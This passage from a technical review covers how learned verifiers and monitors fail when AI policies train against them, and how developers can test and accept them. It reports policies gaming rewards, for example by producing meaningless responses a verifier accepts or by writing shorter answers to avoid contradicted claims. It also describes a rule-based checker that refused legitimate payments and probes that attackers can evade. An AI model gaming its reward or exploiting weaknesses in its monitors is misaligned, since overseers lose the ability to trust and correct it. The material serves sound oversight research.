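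Systematic false acceptances did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from and stalled. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, the effect depended on the word. The OLMo model ended at 64.3% with a word linked to a polite style of answering, but fell to 0.6% with a word linked to a style that replaced the arithmetic with invented program output.

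To explain the difference, the researchers measured each trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain trigger t

An output's true advantage is how much higher the exact checker scores it than other outputs for the same problem. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is already common, training tends to spread the harmful trigger further and the policy collapses. If C(t) is negative but the trigger is rare, the trigger usually disappears, because the policy gets more reward from correct answers than from the few outputs that contain it. If C(t) is positive, the trigger is at least compatible with correct answers, and the policy tends to stall rather than collapse.

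In one comparison, a monitor's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to how the policies turned out. The checker that accepted near misses was narrowed to half its original range, so that it accepted only answers on one side of the truth. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies ended up worse, especially the OLMo model. A plausible reason is that the one-sided errors steadily pushed answers too high or too low.

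J is therefore a measurement of the policy's current outputs, and a developer can't assume that it will stay constant. Even two monitors with the same J on the same outputs can have different effects. In direct preference optimisation, if Δ is how much more the policy favours the better of two responses than it did before training, reversing the label on that pair changes the gradient of the loss by

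β × (gradient of Δ)

Raychev and colleagues point out that this change differs from pair to pair, so the damage depends on which pairs the monitor gets wrong. They did not measure these gradients, so they offer this only as a possible explanation of their results.

### Whether the policy finds the weakness

A flaw in a monitor does no special harm unless the policy comes across it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, the same kind of judge led to collapse in only five of ten seeds. One clean training run is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is safe to train against.

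Some flawed checkers stay harmless for a long time. One set of incomplete programming tests inflated the reward, but the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on other tests was unaffected. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Access to a reliable reference helps, but sometimes not by much. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with the exact one for some training steps. When they used the exact checker every tenth step, training that would otherwise have stalled was mostly just delayed. They had to use it every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

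### A learned verifier that failed near step 450

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure with real learned verifiers. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics. A rule-based program compared each answer with the answer key, and a small language model then rechecked the answers that the program had rejected. The table gives the small model's precision and recall on those answers, averaged over four datasets.

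| Second judge | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55.0 |
| 1.5B model, no extra training | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate but less useful for training. Around step 450, the fine-tuned verifier's reward rose sharply because the policy had found meaningless responses that the verifier accepted. GPT-4o independently graded responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and its scores did not rise similarly and later fell steeply. Without fine-tuning, the verifier's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores.

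The researchers then tested the verifiers with wrong answers designed to fool them. The untrained version accepted 21.7% of one type of these answers, and the fine-tuned version accepted 35.0%. So fine-tuning had increased a weakness that the ordinary accuracy test didn't cover. But the untrained version was also easy to fool, and the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger policy might find it.

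A discriminative verifier gives its verdict without first writing out reasoning. When a policy was trained with one, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout, and the policy was still improving on the AIME exam at the end. The verifier also resisted almost all of the designed attacks. With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78, it had higher static accuracy than the fine-tuned generative verifier, so high accuracy doesn't itself make a verifier fragile. But it was twice the size of the generative verifier and was trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning.

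Raychev and colleagues' results also favour judges that answer directly, without reasoning first, but other evidence doesn't. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Reasoning judges seemed to do better, but the policy's outputs had also fooled the stronger reference judge. A developer can't choose between the two designs on this evidence alone, and a learned reference may fail along with the monitor it checks.

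### How error rates move as the policy improves

A monitor's error rates can change even if the policy never finds an exploit. Suppose a policy makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and a verifier catches 90% of arithmetic slips but only 20% of missing cases. It catches 55% of wrong answers overall. Training removes the arithmetic slips first because they nearly always go unrewarded. Once they are gone, the policy makes fewer mistakes, but the verifier catches only 20% of those that remain.

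Gupta and Joshi cite a fall from 0.68 to 0.17 in the share of wrong answers rejected, but this is only indirect evidence of such drift. The figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who compared models of different strength instead of following one policy through training, and whose verifiers supplied no rewards. A policy trained against a verifier could drift faster than these figures suggest, because training rewards the mistakes the verifier misses. It could also drift more slowly, because the policy may change less during training than a weak model differs from a strong one. For verifiers that have an answer key, Gupta and Joshi call such drift a hypothesis.

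Problem difficulty also affects verifier accuracy. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems into four groups by how often their models solved them. Verifiers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easier problems, but showed no consistent trend in catching wrong ones. In the survey, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. A policy that begins to solve hard problems may therefore get little reward for the progress its developers want.

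Rule-based checkers also tend to reject more correct answers as policies improve. In Huang and colleagues' static tests, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they recognised only 92% of correct answers from models that write long chains of reasoning, and as few as 78% on one difficult dataset. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which are harder to match to the key. According to Gupta and Joshi, generative judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, though one reward model they cite accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

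A few studies have measured errors while a policy was training. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The verifier selects what to check, such as whether a file was really saved, and a second model inspects the computer. On a fixed set of desktop tasks, the trained verifier agreed with a program's verdict 82.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the same model without training. When each was used to reward a policy, agreement was 81.4% for the trained verifier and 77.8% for the untrained one. The trained verifier's lead was 4.2 points in the first half of the run and 3.2 in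 the second.

The advantage lasted as the policy changed, which is encouraging. But the lead was less than half as large as on the fixed set, and because each verifier was judging a different policy, some of the narrowing may come from differences in the policies' outputs. Agreement also depends on how often the policy succeeds, so it is a poor substitute for J. The policy trained with the better verifier solved 47.1% of 280 tasks within four attempts, compared with 45.7% for the policy trained with the other verifier, a difference of four tasks.

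### Signals that are too weak or too strong

A monitor can also fail by giving every output nearly the same score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, found this problem in a system that answers medical questions from retrieved documents. A checker split each answer into separate claims and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or neither. The labels then adjusted the reward:

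reward = answer quality × (1 + checker score) + format penalty

Supported claims raise the checker score, contradicted claims lower it, and neutral claims count as zero. One checker, based on a medical language model's word probabilities, labelled over 97% of claims neutral. Its score was therefore almost always 0, and the policy learned only from the rest of the reward. Part of the problem was that the set-up cut off documents after 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims marked as supported from 0% to 35.7%.

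A checker built on GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem. It marked most claims as supported, and the policy learned to raise its score by writing less, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer to contradict. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130. When the researchers penalised short answers, the policy stopped looking up documents. When they rewarded searching, another shortcut appeared.

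The policy gave its best answers when trained with a smaller classifier that marked 54.0% of claims as supported. Ji and colleagues conclude from their comparison of four checkers that a moderate signal works better than a strong one, but the scores hardly support that ranking. On a measure of similarity to doctors' answers, the policy scored 0.600 with the moderate checker, 0.591 with the strong one and 0.599 with the one that labelled nearly everything neutral. Each result comes from a single seed. With all the repairs, the strong checker's policy reached 0.601. The experiment is stronger evidence that checkers can fail in these two ways than that the moderate one trains a better policy.

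The strength of a checker's signal also depends on the policy. The same classifier marked 54.0% of claims as supported for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 85.3% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The second figure is close to the GPT-based checker's 86.1% for the Qwen2.5 model, but the Qwen3 model did not go through the same series of shortcuts. A checker's approval rate can show that its signal has vanished, but a high rate doesn't show whether the policy is exploiting the checker.

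## Choosing a checkpoint and testing it before use

After training a monitor, a developer must decide which of its checkpoints, if any, to use. The same checkpoint can be good enough for one job and useless for another. Whether a checkpoint is ready therefore depends on the particular use, the policy and the error budget, meaning the rates of missed faults and false alarms that the use can tolerate.

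*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, sorts their uses by whether anything searches for the verifier's mistakes. When a developer filters recorded demonstrations or ranks finished policies, the process that produced the candidates never had access to the scores. Average accuracy is then a fair guide, provided the developer counts false positives and false negatives separately. Training a policy on the scores in effect searches for outputs that the verifier overrates, so one small region of wrong scores can make the verifier unusable. The survey applies the same standard to a verifier that decides in real time whether a robot may act, because its mistakes can damage hardware.

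Error rates also depend on what the monitor is judging. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from the harder GPQA. The same classifier could therefore wrongly block a much larger share of requests at a chemistry laboratory than at a school. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

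### Setting an error budget

Suppose a policy writes 100,000 outputs a day, one in 1,000 is faulty, and people check whatever the monitor flags. A monitor that catches 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 1% sounds accurate. Each day it would flag 90 of the 100 faulty outputs and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real:

precision = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

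If the reviewers can handle 300 alarms a day, at most 210 can be false. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.21%.

| False-alarm rate | Faults caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.21% | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The limit on false positives should depend on the reviewers' capacity and the harm a missed fault would cause, not on the best checkpoint's false-positive rate. A monitor that supplies training rewards needs a separate limit for each kind of wrong answer the policy might produce, because a low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate on one kind, which the policy can learn to exploit.

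### The procedure and its support

| Step | What the developer does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes the use, the pass marks and the tests before looking at results | Standard statistics |
| 2 | Picks a checkpoint and a cut-off on a selection set | Common practice, with a bias that researchers have measured on language models and simulated control |
| 3 | Checks neighbouring checkpoints and other seeds | Measured instability in several kinds of model; the rule itself is a synthesis |
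| 4 | Tests the chosen checkpoint once on an acceptance set | Standard statistics, with partial parallels in laboratories' accounts of their probes |
| 5 | Runs a short trial against an independent reference | Experiments with simulated control and robot rewards |
| 6 | Repeats the tests as the policy changes | Recommendations in two surveys; the timing is a judgment |

The order of the steps and the rules for moving from one to the next are also a synthesis. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on a learned monitor.

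### Fixing the test in advance

If a monitor raises no false alarms on 299 clean outputs, its false-alarm rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, because a monitor with a true rate of 1% would have a probability of only 0.99^299, or just under 0.05, of doing the same. With no false alarms on n clean outputs, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.21% takes about 1,400 outputs. Similarly, if a monitor catches 29 faults out of 29, its detection rate is above 90% at 95% confidence, because 0.9^29 is also just under 0.05.

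Tests that allow no mistakes need few outputs, but many good monitors fail them. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-output test only 22% of the time. It would pass a test that allows up to 12 false alarms in 2,000 outputs 79% of the time, and that test gives at least the same assurance about the 1% limit. The developer has to choose between these tests beforehand. A developer who finds one false alarm in 299 outputs can't decide afterward to allow it, because a test that allows one false alarm needs 473 outputs to support the same claim.

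All these numbers assume that the outputs are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which checkers' failures on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though prompt difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 299 outputs in groups of eight carry about as much information as 63 independent ones, and a clean result would show only that the rate is below about 5%. Taking one output per prompt avoids this correlation.

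The pass marks should also cover the shortcut tests, for example by requiring a minimum J on each conflict set. Otherwise a checkpoint that relies on length could pass on its overall score.

### Choosing on the selection set

Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint favours checkpoints whose scores are high by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each on 500 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so selection bias makes the winner appear about 83.3% accurate, 3.3 points too high.

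Testing every checkpoint on the same items reduces the bias, because an unusually easy test raises all the scores together. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls to about 1.7 points. Trying more candidates increases the bias. Ten seeds with 20 checkpoints each make 200 candidates, and if their errors were independent, the best would look 4.9 points better than it is.

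Smolyanskiy and Shock (*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, 2026) report a case in which this bias affected a conclusion. They used two methods to train policies to land a simulated spacecraft. One method trained the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond, built from recordings of human pilots. The other trained it in the simulator itself. For each method, they picked the best of 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes, then tested it on 100 new ones.

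| Policy | Average return, selection episodes | Average return, new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the world model | 217.48 | 189.53 |
| Trained in the simulator | 193.04 | 183.67 |

The first policy's lead shrank from 24 points to 6, with a 95% interval from −23.6 to 32.2. Earlier versions of the paper reported that this policy was better, but the revised version concludes only that it matches the other. Some of the drop may be due to chance in the new episodes, but both scores moved in the direction expected from selection bias.

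The effect was smaller but just as clear in language models. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics. They split the test questions in half and picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other.

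Larger selection sets helped a little. In 60 maths runs, increasing the selection set from 32 examples to just over 300 improved accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, increasing it from 32 to 1,024 added 0.87 points. Even with the full selection sets, choosing a checkpoint showed no clear advantage over keeping the final one. The estimated gain was 0.01 points in maths (−0.33 to 0.35) and 0.09 in commonsense (−0.06 to 0.22). Picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was worse than keeping the final one, by 0.70 points in maths and 0.96 in commonsense.

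This makes the final checkpoint a reasonable default for monitors too. Another checkpoint should replace it only if its lead is larger than selection alone would produce. The default is harder to justify when a monitor's ability changes sharply during training. The best and worst checkpoints in Chang and colleagues' runs typically differed by only 3.5 points, but the choice may matter much more for a monitor that has just gone through a transition or has begun to deteriorate. It is better to compare checkpoints by J at the planned cut-off than by loss, because J measures the errors that will matter in use.

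### Neighbouring checkpoints and other seeds

A high score between two poor ones is probably due to luck or the kind of instability Wen and colleagues found in pretraining. A workable rule is that the checkpoints immediately before and after the chosen one must also meet the pass marks on the selection set. This takes little extra work, because the developer has already saved and scored them, and it helps avoid choosing a checkpoint at the edge of a transition. If the chosen checkpoint is the last one, the two before it can be used instead.

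Smolyanskiy and Shock averaged each checkpoint's score with those of the three checkpoints on either side, because 20 episodes per checkpoint gave noisy results. Averaging reduces noise but can hide one very bad checkpoint, so the developer should look at the individual scores as well.

A separate test is to repeat the training with other seeds, which shows whether the recipe works reliably. Smolyanskiy and Shock also used their world models to plan landings directly. In five of eight runs with different seeds, the landings got much worse late in training. In one comparison with the same seed and settings, the decline happened on one model of graphics card but not on another. A developer who plans to retrain a monitor whenever the policy changes needs to know about this variation.

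Kramár and colleagues selected among random seeds instead. They trained their probes for Gemini, Google's language model, from many random starting points and found that picking good ones on validation data also improved results on test data. This is a legitimate way to find one good probe, but every seed adds another candidate and so increases the selection bias. The selected probe's performance is also little evidence of how the next one will turn out.

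### The acceptance test

The developer must not use the acceptance set to choose the checkpoint, the seed or the cut-off, and should use it only once. Suppose a developer runs the 299-output test on ten versions of a monitor, each with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, using separate data for each version. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A developer who expects to need ten attempts could require 528 clean outputs without a false alarm each time, which keeps the overall chance of a wrong acceptance below 5%. After a failure, the developer can add the old acceptance set to the selection data, but needs new outputs for the next attempt.

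Kramár and colleagues assembled such data for the Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their tests covered nine kinds of prompt. Five also appeared in training, but only two appeared in the validation data used to set the cut-offs. Four appeared only in the test: long samples of ordinary traffic, long attacks, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by automated red teaming. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three splits. The researchers deliberately drew the validation and test data from different distributions so that they couldn't tune a cut-off to the kind of data they would test it on.

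In the harder test, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common design, which takes a weighted average over the tokens, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Designs that use the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring short stretch of text worked better. But when a team redesigns a probe in response to a test result, it has used that test to select the new design, so it needs fresh data to decide whether to accept the probe.

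These findings informed the probes that Google deployed, but the researchers did not claim to have solved the problem. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and they present probes as one defence among several, including measures aimed at individual users. A developer can reasonably accept a monitor with a known weakness if the error budget lists another safeguard that covers it.

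In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a second developer's probe, built for Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. They set the probe's cut-off to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At that cut-off, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out conversations, while a large language model that read the text detected 72.7%.

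The false-alarm limit would be far too loose for ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor flagged 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The harmless test conversations were deliberately challenging, however, so the rate on everyday use is probably lower. The 93.1% catch rate excludes ambiguous passages, which are likely to be among the hardest to judge. A language model labelled the passages by answering a set of policy questions, and it left a passage unlabelled when its answers pointed to different verdicts. An acceptance set should include such passages, with people deciding the labels if necessary.

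### A cheap check before the trial

Before using a monitor to train a policy, a developer can run the monitor on the untrained policy's outputs and look for good outputs that it rejects. Yu (2026) recommends this in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* for a checker that blocks an AI agent's forbidden actions, such as sending money to a recipient the user never named. The checker, which Yu also used to train the agent, was a program with fixed rules.

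The checker marked 71 of the 570 successful runs in the training data as containing a violation. In 26 of those 71, the action it refused was the one the user had asked for. Yu trained the agent without correcting the rules. In the banking tasks, the checker had refused the only successful payments in the training data, so the agent had no approved payment to learn from. On new tasks, the agent's permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs.

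This problem would not have shown up in the main score. The share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, but the same checker counted the violations, and an agent that stops making payments can't make a forbidden one. For a learned monitor, the check takes little work because people need to label only the outputs where the monitor disagrees with some other sign of success.

### A short trial with an independent reference

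Replaying stored outputs can't show what a policy will do once it trains on the monitor. Gupta and Joshi cite a learned verifier that was a far more accurate classifier than a rule-based checker, yet improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Smolyanskiy and Shock tried to predict from stored data which of their world models would fail at planning. They screened 108 statistics, and none passed a test that allowed for the number of candidates. The most promising statistic had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the original runs, but in 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of the outcome were −0.17 and −0.09. They conclude that the practical answer is to run a small number of real trials. The same difficulty applies to monitors, since stored data doesn't contain the situations that a new policy will create.

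Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, worked out rules for deciding whether such a trial is informative. They had several candidate reward functions for training a simulated robot, written as code by people or by a language model. At a given point in training, they copied the current policy, trained each copy briefly with a different reward, and scored all the copies on the real task. They repeated the comparison and trusted it only if

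- the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats, and
- the 95% lower bound on its winning margin was above 0.01.

If a comparison failed the test, a conservative default was kept instead of the apparent winner. The table shows the results for a task in which a robot arm manipulates a cabinet. A and B are two of the three rewards, and a dash marks a failed comparison.

| Policy checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
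|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | – | B | B |
| 1,500 | A | A | – | B |
| 2,000 | – | – | – | – |

At checkpoint 500, the policy was too weak for the differences between the rewards to matter, so even the longest trial was uninformative. A developer who tests monitors on a weak policy could likewise conclude that a good monitor is no better than a bad one. The failures at checkpoint 2,000 show that testing on a later policy doesn't guarantee a clear comparison.

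At checkpoint 1,500, short trials reliably favoured A and the longest one reliably favoured B. Passing the test therefore shows that a comparison is repeatable, but not that the winner would be the better choice for a full training run. The 75% rule is also weak by itself. The agreement rates in the paper are consistent with four repeats per comparison, and if three rewards were equally good, one of them would win at least three of four repeats a third of the time. The test therefore has to rely mostly on the margin requirement to rule out chance wins.

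Wu and colleagues also chose when to switch rewards using one group of seeds, fixed the schedule, and then evaluated it on five others. On the cabinet task with handwritten rewards, the schedule reached a peak success score of 0.394 on the new seeds, close to its average of 0.389 in the main experiment. Using the final reward from the start averaged 0.215 in the main experiment. Scores varied so much between seeds that the difference between those two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.305), so the experiment is better evidence about how to run a trial than about which schedule to use.

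A trial also needs a judge other than the monitor. Wan and colleagues propose a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained on. The panel and the training monitor both score the policy's first and last checkpoints, and the developer calculates

share of the gain that transfers = panel's gain / training monitor's gain

Suppose the monitor accepts 50% of outputs before training and 80% after it, while the panel accepts 48% and 57%. The panel's gain is 9 points and the monitor's is 30, so the ratio is 0.3, and the panel confirms less than a third of the improvement. A negative ratio means the policy got worse by the panel's standard while its reward rose. The ratio is unstable when the monitor's gain is small, and it is meaningful only if both scores use the same scale. Wan and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured it for a robot verifier.

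Similar models on a panel may make many of the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis of nine leading language-model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. If a program with an answer key can't serve as the reference, people should label at least a sample of the outputs, including some that both the monitor and the panel accepted.

The trial supports conclusions only about training runs of similar length. The learned verifier that Huang and colleagues studied failed near step 450, so a 100-step trial would have ended before the failure. If the full run is much longer than the trial, the developer should keep the independent reference running alongside it and stop training if the reward rises but the reference score doesn't.

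For a monitor that only raises alarms, the equivalent trial is to run it on live traffic without acting on its alarms. People then label a sample of the flagged outputs and a sample of the unflagged ones, which is needed to find faults the monitor missed. Replaying stored attacks is also useful, but it is an easier test than facing live attackers. When Alfano and colleagues replayed earlier attacks on Beam, treating flagged attacks as blocked cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the people who wrote those attacks could not adjust them to evade the probe.

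### Retesting as the policy changes

A cut-off that flags 1% of clean outputs today will keep doing so only while new outputs resemble the ones the developer used to set it. Statisticians call the formal version of this condition exchangeability. Wan and colleagues point out that training a policy on the monitor's scores breaks it. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantees hold only in the long run, not for any particular batch of outputs.

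Even a monitor with constant error rates can go over budget. If the policy in the earlier example improves until only one output in 5,000 is faulty, the monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 18 faults a day and still raises about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real falls from 8% to under 2%, and reviewers who find so few faults may stop looking carefully.

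Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol asks researchers to measure the verifier's errors twice, on what the policy writes before training and again on what it writes afterwards. They can report either the two error rates or J with a confidence interval. The protocol also asks them to

- record the version and settings of the verifier
- attack model-based verifiers deliberately
- plot a trusted reward beside the training reward
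- report both the best and the final policy checkpoint, with results for several seeds.

Wan and colleagues recommend six measures for scores that developers use only for selection and three for scores that serve as optimisation targets. The first six are the number of independent trials, the two error rates, the source of the outputs, agreement with human labels, calibration, and performance on a new type of robot. The other three are the share of the gain that transfers, the change in error between the first and last policy checkpoints, and the false positives that a deliberate search can find.

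Both lists describe what to measure and leave the pass marks to the developer, but they differ on timing. Gupta and Joshi ask for error rates at two points, while Wan and colleagues would run their panel at every policy checkpoint. Human labels are expensive, so a compromise is to run the panel often and collect new labels when its verdicts start to diverge from the monitor's. The developer should run a new acceptance test, using outputs from the current policy, whenever there is a new version of the policy, a new group of users or a change to the monitor. The old test set is still worth keeping, because any change in the monitor's scores on the same outputs must come from the monitor.
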